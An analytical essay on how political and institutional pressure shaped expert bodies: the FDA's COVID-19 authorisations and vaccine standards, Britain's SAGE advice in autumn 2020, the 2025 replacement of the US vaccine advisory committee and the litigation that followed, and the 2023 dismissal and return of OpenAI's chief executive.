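Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that a few early reports suggested might help against COVID-19. On 18 March 2020 the health secretary, Alex Azar, told Hahn and another official to make sure they were looking at it, after a Fox News presenter mentioned a manufacturer on her programme. The next day Trump, standing beside Hahn, said the drug could be "a game changer". He soon cited a French study of only 36 patients, which scientists widely criticised.

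On 28 March the FDA authorised the drug for certain hospital patients. It relied on small studies suggesting that the drug could have some effect, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. The Select Subcommittee documented a good deal of attention from the president and Azar before this decision, but no order to authorise the drug. The standard of evidence was so low that FDA officials could have reached the same decision without that attention.

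In April the FDA warned that hydroxychloroquine could disturb the heart's rhythm, and on 15 June the agency revoked the authorisation because the drug was unlikely to work and its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. Hahn said the doctors on the White House's coronavirus task force agreed.

Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to Trump with no medical training, then tried to get the authorisation back. His assistant Steven Hatfill, a doctor volunteering at the White House, drafted a new request and passed it to the Henry Ford Health System, a hospital group in Detroit, to submit as its own. Hatfill told a cardiologist there never to mention the White House alongside his name. The hospital group applied on 6 July for permission to use the drug for prevention and early treatment, and the FDA refused in August. In September Hatfill urged Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, to have Hahn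 dismissed.

Hahn told investigators that some of Navarro's pressure had been inappropriate. It was clearly political interference, since the law gave the decision to the FDA. The pressure failed, but by the summer Hahn could cite a large study that had found no benefit, which an official under pressure in March could not have done.

The refusal also had a limited effect on doctors, who could still prescribe the drug because the FDA had long ago approved it for other diseases. In July, officials in Azar's department drafted a document to remind doctors that they could do so.

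### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and contains their antibodies. The FDA wanted randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, but Hahn said the agency struggled to persuade academic researchers to run them. In April it instead set up a programme with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to give patients plasma and record their outcomes. Everyone in the programme received plasma, so researchers could compare antibody-rich plasma with weaker plasma, but could not compare plasma with ordinary care.

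By the end of July the FDA was preparing to authorise plasma around the second week of August. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, and other officials objected that there was too little evidence of a benefit. The FDA decided to gather more data. According to press reports cited by the Select Subcommittee, Trump told Collins "you doctors are killing me" and wanted the authorisation by Friday 21 August, three days before the Republican convention opened. On 22 August he accused the FDA on Twitter of stalling until after the election. The FDA authorised plasma the next morning.

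The FDA might have acted that weekend even without political pressure, although the timing makes it look as if the agency had given in. On 21 August Peter Marks, the head of its centre for vaccines and blood products, had told Hahn that he expected an analysis of new plasma samples by the 23rd. Some FDA officials had also supported an authorisation before Collins objected. The pressure may have sped up the analysis, but nobody has shown that it reversed a decision.

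The damage from the rushed announcement is easier to see. Marks had reported a 35 percent improvement in survival among patients under 80 who were not on a ventilator and had received the stronger plasma within three days of diagnosis. This was a relative improvement over weaker plasma. At a White House press conference, Hahn said that of 100 people sick with COVID-19, plasma would have saved 35. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 patients given weaker plasma die. Cutting those deaths by 35 percent leaves 6.5, so the stronger plasma saves 3.5 patients in every 100, a tenth of the number Hahn gave.

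Outside scientists complained immediately, and Hahn apologised the next day without clearing the apology with the administration. He also reassigned the press officer whom the White House had insisted on placing at the FDA. Azar's department then directed the agency to cancel its contract with the consultant who had advised Hahn to apologise.

The FDA did not hold a public advisory committee meeting on hydroxychloroquine or plasma before authorising them. A meeting would have taken time, but it would have let members question the 35 percent figure before the president announced it.

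### The two-month standard for vaccines

For vaccines, the FDA set its main conditions before anyone knew which products would work. In June 2020 it recommended that a vaccine be at least 50 percent more effective than a placebo, as the FDA (2021) later told Congress. That summer it also decided to ask for safety data covering at least two months after the final dose for at least half of the participants. Hahn said the agency based this period on published research and its own experience of when side effects appear. Staff informally told the manufacturers about it while the companies were still designing their phase 3 trials, the large final trials that test whether a vaccine works.

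This standard made a vaccine before the election on 3 November almost impossible. Half of the participants would have needed their second dose by 4 September, 60 days before the election, and their first by 14 August, because the doses were three weeks apart. Even that schedule left no time for the company to prepare its application or for the FDA to review it.

In September the FDA sent a formal version of the standard to Azar's department and the White House for clearance. Officials in Azar's office questioned whether two months was appropriate, and Meadows and others in the White House objected that it would cause delay. Hahn refused to change it. He told investigators that the matter needed to stay scientific and that any change "would be obviously reported and would further reduce vaccine confidence". On 23 September Trump called the standard "a political move" and said the White House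 might not approve it. That weekend Marks sent Hahn the World Health Organization's proposed criteria, which would have required more safety data than the FDA's.

The guidance was still held up on 29 September. That day Marks warned Hahn that the ambiguity was causing more problems than a decision either way would, and circulated a draft appendix to the briefing papers for the FDA's vaccine advisory committee, which would review applications in public. The appendix summarised the advice the agency had already given to manufacturers, including the request for two months of data.

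The FDA published the papers on 6 October. Hahn told the White House they were coming out but did not ask for permission. Later that day Meadows called to say the formal guidance was now approved, and Trump complained on Twitter of "another political hit job".

Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied for authorisation on 20 November. The advisory committee reviewed the application in a public meeting on 10 December, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to go ahead. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines immediately. According to press reports, Meadows threatened to seek Hahn's resignation if the FDA did not authorise the vaccine that day. Hahn recalled an unfinished remark that might have been about his job. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December. By then the pressure could have changed the timing by days at most, because the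 agency had already decided and Pfizer had collected the safety data.

### Why the White House did not override it

The White House could hold back a guidance document, but the companies had known its contents since the summer and the FDA would still judge their applications. To get rid of the standard, Trump needed Hahn or a new commissioner to abandon it. Either way, the FDA would have been visibly changing a rule it had written before the results were known, and Hahn argued against the change by pointing to the likely publicity.

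The advisory committee helped before its members had discussed any vaccine. The FDA routinely publishes briefing papers for such meetings, so Marks and Hahn could use one to release the standard without White House clearance. Once the standard was public, withholding the formal guidance achieved very little. Counts of how often the FDA follows its advisers' votes do not capture this use of a committee.

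The manufacturers also had an interest in strict review. Vaccines are given mostly to healthy people, who can easily refuse them and would have been harder to persuade if a manufacturer had seemed to be helping a president win an election. In September nine companies developing vaccines jointly pledged to apply for authorisation only after showing safety and efficacy in a phase 3 trial. The pledge was looser than the FDA's standard because it allowed companies to apply with less than two months of data. Banks seldom had a comparable reason to want strict supervision.

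The record does not show how much each of these influences mattered, because they all operated at the same time. Plasma is a partial comparison. The FDA had not published a minimum benefit for it or scheduled a public meeting, and it authorised the treatment the day after the president complained. The vaccine case passes a demanding test of influence, because the White House wanted a shorter period and did not get it. Most of the credit belongs to the agency's staff and commissioner, who used the committee's papers to make their position public.

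### Did waiting cost lives?

Trump told Hahn that he wanted vaccines as soon as possible to save lives, and thousands of Americans were dying of COVID-19 every week. A rough formula gives the cost of delaying a vaccine that works:

deaths = *N* × *m* × *e* × *t*

Here *N* is the number of people who would have received the vaccine earlier, *m* is each person's daily chance of dying of the disease, *e* is the share of those deaths the vaccine prevents, and *t* is the delay in days. If two million older people each face a daily risk of 1 in 10,000, and the vaccine prevents 90 percent of deaths, a ten-day delay leads to 1,800 more deaths. These inputs are invented. The Select Subcommittee, which criticised the White House for its haste, did not estimate how many deaths waiting would have caused.

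Estimating the effect of the two-month standard requires knowing how many doses were ready and when the trials had recorded enough infections to show that the vaccines worked. If those results arrived only in November, dropping the standard in September would have saved little time. The delay from the FDA's final review is easier to estimate, because the United Kingdom authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States.

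The case for waiting rests on public confidence in the vaccine as well as its safety. If an authorisation just before the election had led 5 percent of 200 million adults to refuse the vaccine, 10 million people would have gone without its protection. Nobody can know whether that would have happened, but Hahn's concern was reasonable because the president had publicly tied the vaccine to the election.

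### Monitoring boards inside trials

Another kind of board, the data and safety monitoring board, sees the evidence before a regulator does. In a blinded trial, participants and their doctors do not know who has received the vaccine and who a placebo, and the company usually doesn't know either. The board's independent experts can look at the unblinded results while the trial continues. They can recommend stopping it if the product seems harmful, if it is already clearly effective or if the trial has little chance of success. Biogen stopped its two aducanumab trials in 2019 after an independent monitoring committee concluded that they had little chance of success.

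In March 2021 the board monitoring AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial objected to the company's press release about the results. On Monday 22 March AstraZeneca had announced that its vaccine was 79 percent effective. The interim analysis covered 32,449 participants and 141 symptomatic cases, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. Late that day the board told the company and two government agencies that the announcement might rest on outdated information. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the concern public soon after midnight and said the company "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data" (Gale, 2021). In its letter, the board put the efficacy at 69 to 74 percent, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021).

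A vaccine's efficacy can change quickly as cases accumulate. If the vaccine and placebo groups are the same size, it is

1 − (cases in the vaccine group ÷ cases in the placebo group)

With 21 cases among vaccinated people and 100 in the placebo group, efficacy is 79 percent. If the latest data bring the totals to 35 and 125, efficacy falls to 72 percent. A company that stops counting at a convenient date can therefore publish a figure that is correctly calculated but too favourable.

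Within days AstraZeneca published an updated estimate of 76 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that the board had an effect, because the company had already announced its figure and revised it after the objection. The board had no authority over press releases, but it had access to data that outsiders lacked, and a government agency was willing to publicise its complaint. The disagreement was only about a few percentage points, and every figure was well above the FDA's minimum of 50 percent. Making it public overnight may have reduced public trust in the vaccine, but so might a later discovery that the board had kept quiet.

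### Britain's advisers and the autumn of 2020

British ministers had to decide whether to close businesses and limit contact between households, since no agency could make those decisions for them. They took advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a committee of outside experts and government scientists. According to a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), SAGE's role is to give advice, and elected politicians decide after weighing it against other considerations.

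With infections rising again, SAGE concluded on 21 September 2020 that the country needed a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring them down. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chose weaker measures, including the "rule of six", a limit on the size of gatherings that SAGE had warned was unlikely to work. On 12 October he announced three tiers of local restrictions for England. SAGE published the minutes of its September meeting later that day (Meyer, 2020). England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November.

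The argument for acting early comes from how infections grow. Suppose that they double every two weeks without a lockdown and halve in two weeks with one. After a two-week circuit breaker, infections would be at half their starting level instead of double, which puts the epidemic four weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. With no lockdown, they would grow about ninefold in the 45 days between SAGE's meeting and the November lockdown. But infections would rise again once the circuit breaker ended, so it would mainly have delayed the epidemic, and its value would have depended on how the government used the extra time.

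The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, reported on these decisions in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened the November lockdown or possibly avoided it. In her statement (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), Hallett called the government's repeated failures "inexcusable" because scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic. The Inquiry estimated from modelling that locking down a week earlier in March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, but its summary contains no such figure for the autumn.

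Johnson accused Hallett of "breathtaking inconsistency" and said she seemed to want more lockdowns when much of the world thought they had been "probably wildly overdone", according to Radio Royal's *Boris Johnson rejects muddled Covid inquiry report*. The charge of inconsistency is weak, because Hallett argued that earlier and shorter restrictions could have reduced the need for long ones. His case is stronger on the harm lockdowns do. They damage people's incomes, education and health, and a committee asked mainly about a virus may not give that damage enough weight.

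The advisers had also been wrong before. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, admitted that scientists had mistakenly believed in early 2020 that they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave, the BBC reported. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former adviser, said experts had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions at the start of that year, according to another BBC report. This record gave ministers a reason to question SAGE in September, but the early mistakes included underestimating how fast the virus spread, which was not a good reason to act more slowly the second time.

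The other UK governments also departed from their advice. Welsh ministers heard on 5 October that they needed further restrictions but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown. Ministers in Northern Ireland imposed four weeks of restrictions, although their advisers had recommended six. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures. According to the Inquiry, these slowed the growth in cases and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Scottish result is stronger evidence for early action than for a circuit breaker, and Scotland differs from England in population density and many other ways.

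The Inquiry accepted that ministers need not always follow scientific advice. Its executive summary, reproduced in *Covid Inquiry* (2025) on the local blog East Devon Watch, adds that the reasons for rejecting advice, and the consequences, must be clearly understood. The public did not learn what SAGE had recommended until three weeks after the meeting, by which time Johnson had announced a different policy. Ministers could therefore reject the advice in September without having to explain why. By contrast, the FDA's advisory papers were public two months before the agency authorised a vaccine.

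Hallett found that SAGE had given high-quality advice very quickly, but that the government had not made its aims clear to the group. She recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly, which would widen the range of people ministers hear from but would not oblige ministers to respond to the advice they receive.

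## The replacement of the US vaccine advisory committee in 2025

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) and began appointing replacements. Boris Johnson, by contrast, had left his scientists in place when he rejected their advice in 2020. ACIP recommends who should receive a vaccine once the FDA has allowed it onto the market. It advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, which publishes the national vaccine schedules.

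### Why an advisory vote has large effects

The health secretary appoints ACIP's members, and the CDC director decides whether to adopt their recommendations. In *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), government lawyers therefore call ACIP "a primarily advisory body" and point out that its recommendations affect insurance coverage only after the director adopts them.

Congress has written ACIP into several laws, which the federal judge Brian Murphy (2026) describes in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Most private insurers must pay in full for any vaccine with an ACIP recommendation in effect. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and veterans' health benefits also depend on ACIP's recommendations. Under a programme called Vaccines for Children, the government buys vaccines for children from poorer families, using a list that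 ACIP must by law draw up. The CDC's schedule also affects which vaccines fall under a federal compensation scheme that protects doctors from lawsuits.

Some states let pharmacists give only the vaccines that ACIP recommends, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. So although ACIP's votes formally only advise one official, they can determine whether patients pay for a vaccine and whether their local pharmacy offers it.

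CDC directors usually followed the committee's advice, but they did not have to. In September 2021, CDC director Rochelle Walensky overruled one of its votes and recommended COVID-19 boosters for people whose jobs put them at high risk of infection. This was an ordinary disagreement between an adviser and a decision-maker. She departed from the advice publicly, and the members stayed on the committee.

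### The dismissal and Kennedy's reasons

Kennedy had questioned vaccine safety for years before he took office in February 2025. On 27 May he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children, without consulting ACIP. He dismissed the committee on 9 June and named eight new members two days later. The American Medical Association said he had broken a promise he made to Senator Bill Cassidy before his confirmation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fired vaccine panel experts received thousands from Big Pharma*.

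Kennedy said the committee was "plagued with persistent conflicts of interest". He also wrote that most members probably meant to serve the public, and that the problem was "their immersion in a system of industry-aligned incentives", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Ousted ACIP members fire back at RFK Jr.'s 'destabilizing' decisions*. Public records can show whether members had financial conflicts, but not whether they were immersed in such a system, which is closer to a claim of cultural capture. Kennedy may have had another motive. The New York Times' *Party Politics Is Said to Have Played a Role in Kennedy’s Firing* cites a White House official and a person familiar with Kennedy's thinking, who said he was also concerned about members' ties to Democrats.

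### What the payment records show

Kennedy said at a confirmation hearing that 97 percent of ACIP's members had conflicts of interest. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, trace this figure to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. They counted the financial conflicts that members declared at 99 voting meetings between 2000 and 2024, and found that the average share of voting members with a conflict fell from 42.8 percent to 5 percent over that period. Research funding was the most common conflict. Since 2016, fewer than 1 percent of members had declared consulting income, and fewer than 1 percent stock or royalties.

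These figures depend on what members chose to declare. Kennedy cited a 2009 inspector general's report which found that 87 percent of the CDC's advisers had more than one type of omission in their 2007 forms. The Washington Examiner notes, however, that the report did not single out ACIP. The declarations may also overstate the problem, because they include past relationships and some that the CDC would not count as conflicts.

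Reuters' *Analysis-Kennedy’s ouster of US vaccine advisers puts pharma ties under scrutiny* checked the dismissed members against a federal database of payments reported by drug companies, covering 2017 to 2023. Six had received $80 or less in total over the seven years. Seven had received between $4,000 and $55,000 for consulting, speaking, travel or meals, and at least three were not in professions the database covers. Some of the payments were made before the member joined ACIP. Oliver Brooks, for example, joined in 2021 and had received nearly $44,000 from the vaccine maker Sanofi, most of it in 2017 and 2018.

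ACIP's rules required members to sell any stock in vaccine makers and stop consulting for them before joining. Members could keep running vaccine trials funded by a company, but had to abstain from votes on that company's products and on rival vaccines. According to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*, only one of the 17 members had declared a potential conflict, and she had recused herself. Reuters reports that Bonnie Maldonado, a Stanford specialist in children's infectious diseases, took part in research that received $4.65 million from Pfizer. She abstained from a vote on COVID-19 vaccines in June 2024 but took part in a COVID-related vote that October.

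The records do not support dismissing all 17 members for taking industry money, although a secretary could reasonably have asked why Maldonado voted in October or whether the rules on research grants were too relaxed. Kennedy did not name a conflict for any individual member or explain how one had changed a recommendation. He therefore showed neither the policy shift nor the industry action that Carpenter and Moss require.

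The database lists no payments to Kennedy's first eight appointees beyond small reimbursements for meals. However, it covers only money from companies, and three of the eight had filed statements in court cases against vaccine makers, two of them for pay. Kennedy had a financial interest in litigation over Merck's vaccine Gardasil and promised to transfer that interest to his adult son. Genevieve Kanter told Reuters that the new members' vetting should also cover any stake in treatments promoted as alternatives to vaccines.

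### How Kennedy chose the new members

Choosing an ACIP member used to take about two years. The CDC invited nominations widely, applicants submitted references and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed them. Myron Levin, who chaired ACIP in the early 2000s, told The Dispatch that these procedures had improved gradually over decades. Kennedy had been in office less than four months when he named his first eight members. Murphy found that Kennedy's department had not published the usual notice and had ignored the standing application process.

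ACIP's charter requires members to have expertise in areas such as immunisation practice, vaccine research or vaccine safety. Murphy found that at most six of the committee's 15 members in March 2026 had meaningful experience with vaccines. He included two recent arrivals in the six without examining their records. The others included a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon, who were experienced in their own fields but had no vaccine expertise on record.

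Judge Murphy found that Retsef Levi, one of the appointees, had insufficient expertise. Levi said he was puzzled that a judge felt able to assess scientists' qualifications, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. His objection is fair, but Murphy was mainly comparing the members with the committee's own charter, and the government had given him little besides the short biographies on ACIP's website. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Aaron Siri, a lawyer who sympathises with the new members, blames government lawyers for not submitting the members' full records. Those records might have changed Murphy's view of some of them.

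Kennedy also removed outside medical organisations from ACIP's working groups, on the grounds that they were "special interest groups". The working groups review the evidence and draft the recommendations that the full committee votes on, so Kennedy had changed who prepared the committee's decisions in addition to replacing its members.

### The new committee's votes and the 2026 schedule

In June 2025 the new committee recommended that manufacturers stop using thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, in flu vaccines. In September it voted to end the routine recommendation for the COVID-19 vaccine, under which doctors give it by default unless there is a reason not to. Vaccination would instead be an individual decision, discussed by doctor and patient in each case. The committee also voted to restrict the combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, according to Pharmacy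 Times' *Overhaul of Childhood Vaccine Guidance Blocked by Federal Judge in Massachusetts* (2026).

In December the committee voted 8–3 to make hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose given at birth, an individual decision for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. The CDC put the thimerosal, COVID-19 and hepatitis B recommendations into its schedules.

A CDC director could have refused to adopt these recommendations, as Walensky did in 2021. But in August 2025 the administration fired the new director, Susan Monarez. According to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee, Kennedy had told her to resign unless she dismissed career scientists and approved vaccine recommendations in advance, and she had refused. If the report is accurate, the evidence of political interference is stronger for her firing than for the dismissal of the committee, because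 the decision to adopt a recommendation was hers.

On 5 January 2026 the acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. President Trump had asked the health department to bring the American schedule closer to those of other developed countries. O'Neill acted on advice from the heads of the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the agency that runs Medicare, and did not consult ACIP, even though Kennedy had chosen its members. But the administration still needed the committee for some purposes. Its vice chair, Robert Malone, had written in December that ACIP would have to vote to bring Vaccines for Children into line with the new schedule.

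The government told the court that it wanted to rebuild public trust in order to raise vaccination rates for widely accepted vaccines, such as the measles vaccine. Murphy replied that this did not address the medical groups' evidence about the diseases whose vaccines the CDC had downgraded.

### The court order and the appeal

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026, two days before ACIP was due to meet, Murphy suspended most of the changes while the case continues. He reasoned that Congress had tied so many benefits to ACIP's recommendations that the CDC could not rewrite the schedule without at least considering the committee's advice. He also found that the new committee probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced". During the hearings he asked whether a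 court could review a CDC policy encouraging people to catch measles, and the government's lawyer said it could not.

The order is preliminary. Murphy decided that the medical groups were likely to win, and he called it a close question whether they would suffer irreparable harm without the order. In April, the government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments.

| Decision | Position in early December 2026 |
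|---|---|
| Dismissal of the 17 members | Stands; the order did not reinstate them |
| Kennedy's May 2025 instruction on COVID-19 vaccines | Not suspended; the judge doubted he could review it |
| January 2026 childhood schedule | Suspended; no appeal |
| Votes of the new committee in 2025 | Suspended; no appeal |
| Appointment of 13 new members | Suspended; appeal heard on 6 October, no ruling reported |

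At the October hearing, the chief judge of the appeals court, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law allowed a judge to block the appointees, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The government could therefore win its appeal. Even then, the old schedule would remain in force and the 2025 votes suspended until the courts decide the rest of the case. A group of states is also challenging the changes in a separate lawsuit, which New York joined in the autumn, according to The Defender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*. The Defender's publisher, Children's Health Defense, is critical of vaccines and is trying to join the AAP's case.

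ACIP has not met since December 2025. The government blames the order, arguing that any new appointments would bring it straight back to court. But Murphy had declined to forbid meetings and said that choosing a lawful committee was the department's job. Siri, despite his sympathies, also thinks the department could have appointed new members at any time. The CDC asked for nominations on 30 October. The commentator Jefferey Jaxen reports in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that the next meeting is scheduled for February 2027.

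### Where doctors, states and insurers turned

In August 2025 the AAP published its own vaccine schedule. Kennedy warned the same day that doctors who departed from the CDC's list would lose their protection from lawsuits. Some states wrote earlier schedules into law, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.’s Changes to Vaccine Schedule, Advisers Paused by Judge*. The health insurers' trade group promised that its members would cover all ACIP-recommended vaccines without charge through 2027.

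These substitutes leave gaps. The insurers' promise is voluntary, and Money Talks News notes that state insurance laws do not apply to employers who pay their workers' medical costs themselves. Such plans cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through a job. A medical society's recommendation also cannot oblige an insurer to pay for a new vaccine. In August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but there was no working committee to recommend it. Medicare pays for it because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the Medicare law, but some younger patients have had to pay for it themselves. The court order has therefore had a drawback too, although patients can still get a standard flu vaccine free.

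### Control through appointment and removal

Kennedy redirected ACIP without a new law. The CDC revised the committee's charter in December 2025, but Murphy found that the changes did not matter to the case. The laws on insurance and children's vaccines refer to ACIP by name, so the new members' recommendations had the same legal effects as the old members'. The committee also continued to meet in public and record its votes. Publicity had helped the FDA defend its vaccine standard in 2020, but it did not protect ACIP's members, because Kennedy was willing to dismiss them in public.

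The power to remove members is also the normal remedy for a captured committee. If drug companies had controlled ACIP, a secretary who could not replace its members would have had to accept bad advice for years. Malone and Malone report in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency under President Biden also replaced two whole scientific committees in 2021, and that a court rejected a challenge to this. Robert Malone is one of the 13 suspended appointees, so he has an interest in the comparison. It is a good argument that mass dismissal need not be unlawful, but Murphy objected to how Kennedy chose the replacements.

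Fixed terms would slow down a takeover. If a committee has *n* seats, each with a term of *T* years, and the terms end at regular intervals, a new secretary who can only fill vacancies needs about

*T* × *m* ÷ *n*

years to appoint a majority of *m* members. With 17 seats, four-year terms and a majority of nine, this takes about 2.1 years. Kennedy, who could dismiss members at will, had a committee made up entirely of his own appointees within two days. But fixed terms would delay an honest secretary's repair of a captured committee by just as long.

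A requirement to show cause would better distinguish between the two situations. A secretary could still remove a member quickly, but would first have to publish evidence against that person, and then fill the seat through open selection. Kennedy might have been able to make a case against one or two members over their research funding, but it would have been much harder to make one against the six who had received $80 or less in seven years.

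## OpenAI's board from the 2023 dismissal of its chief executive to 2026

Kennedy could replace the vaccine advisers because the law let him remove them. In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. No investor, employee or official had the legal power to remove those directors, yet within five days they had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

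### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because building more capable models required enormous capital, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The directors owed no duty to investors, whose profits OpenAI capped. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

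Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion and supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, but had no seat on the board. The directors chose their own successors. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president), Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist), and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive.

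### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said in a public statement, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that day, and the board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

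Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision. On Sunday night the board instead appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Staff then signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and wrote that the company had promised jobs for everyone. According to EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of an academic paper, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees made the threat. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

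Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes and had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

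One of those processes was a joint deployment safety board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed new models before release. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that he told directors this board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The outside directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

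If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's directors, like Silicon Valley Bank's, depended on managers for information about how well those managers were following the rules. The accounts come mostly from people who lost the dispute, but they rest partly on documents. In a deposition for a later lawsuit, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, with screenshots mostly from Murati.

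Taylor and Summers had meanwhile overseen the law firm WilmerHale's review of the dismissal. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

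This finding seems to contradict the paper that EIN Presswire summarises, according to which the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". The two are easier to reconcile if the directors objected to no particular product but thought they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety checks. They would then have had good reason to act even if no product was dangerous, because they would not have expected to hear about one that was. The new directors chose the law firm and decided how much of its report to publish, so the published summary of that report is weaker evidence than the full text would be.

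### Why the board backed down

There was never much doubt that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman and appoint somebody else. They dismissed him and appointed two replacements in succession. But OpenAI's value lay mainly in its staff, its investors' money and Microsoft's computers, and the board could not force the staff to stay or the investors and Microsoft to keep supporting the company.

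A simple calculation shows why even directors who cared nothing for profit might give in. Suppose they rated OpenAI's worth to its mission at 60 under Altman and 100 under a new chief executive with all the staff in place. If a share *s* of the staff leaves and the worth falls in proportion, the company without Altman is worth

100 × (1 − *s*)

This score falls below 60 if more than 40 percent of employees leave. The scores are invented, but about 91 percent of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave. They could also have built much the same models at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to continue if OpenAI disappeared.

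Nobody knows how many of the employees who signed the letter would have left. They risked little by signing, and Microsoft would have had to find a way to replace their OpenAI shares, which were worth a great deal of money. Employees were about to sell some of those shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Loyalty to Altman and fear of losing money both gave them reason to sign, so the letter is poor evidence of what they thought about the board's complaints.

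The directors had also prepared badly. Toner later explained that they kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop it. They may have been right, but the secrecy meant staff and investors heard a serious accusation without evidence, while Altman's supporters spoke freely. By contrast, in 2020 the FDA had told vaccine makers about its two-month standard long before the White House objected to it. If the OpenAI board had put its complaints in writing, set a deadline and told Microsoft what it was doing, it might still have lost, but it would have been harder to portray as reckless.

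According to the paper that EIN Presswire summarises, the dismissal probably backfired, because the staff reportedly most concerned with safety, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start rival companies. This is plausible but hard to prove, since they left six months or more later and might have left anyway. In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley drew the broader lesson that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

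### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024. Altman at first led it with Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024). This put the chief executive on a committee meant to check his decisions.

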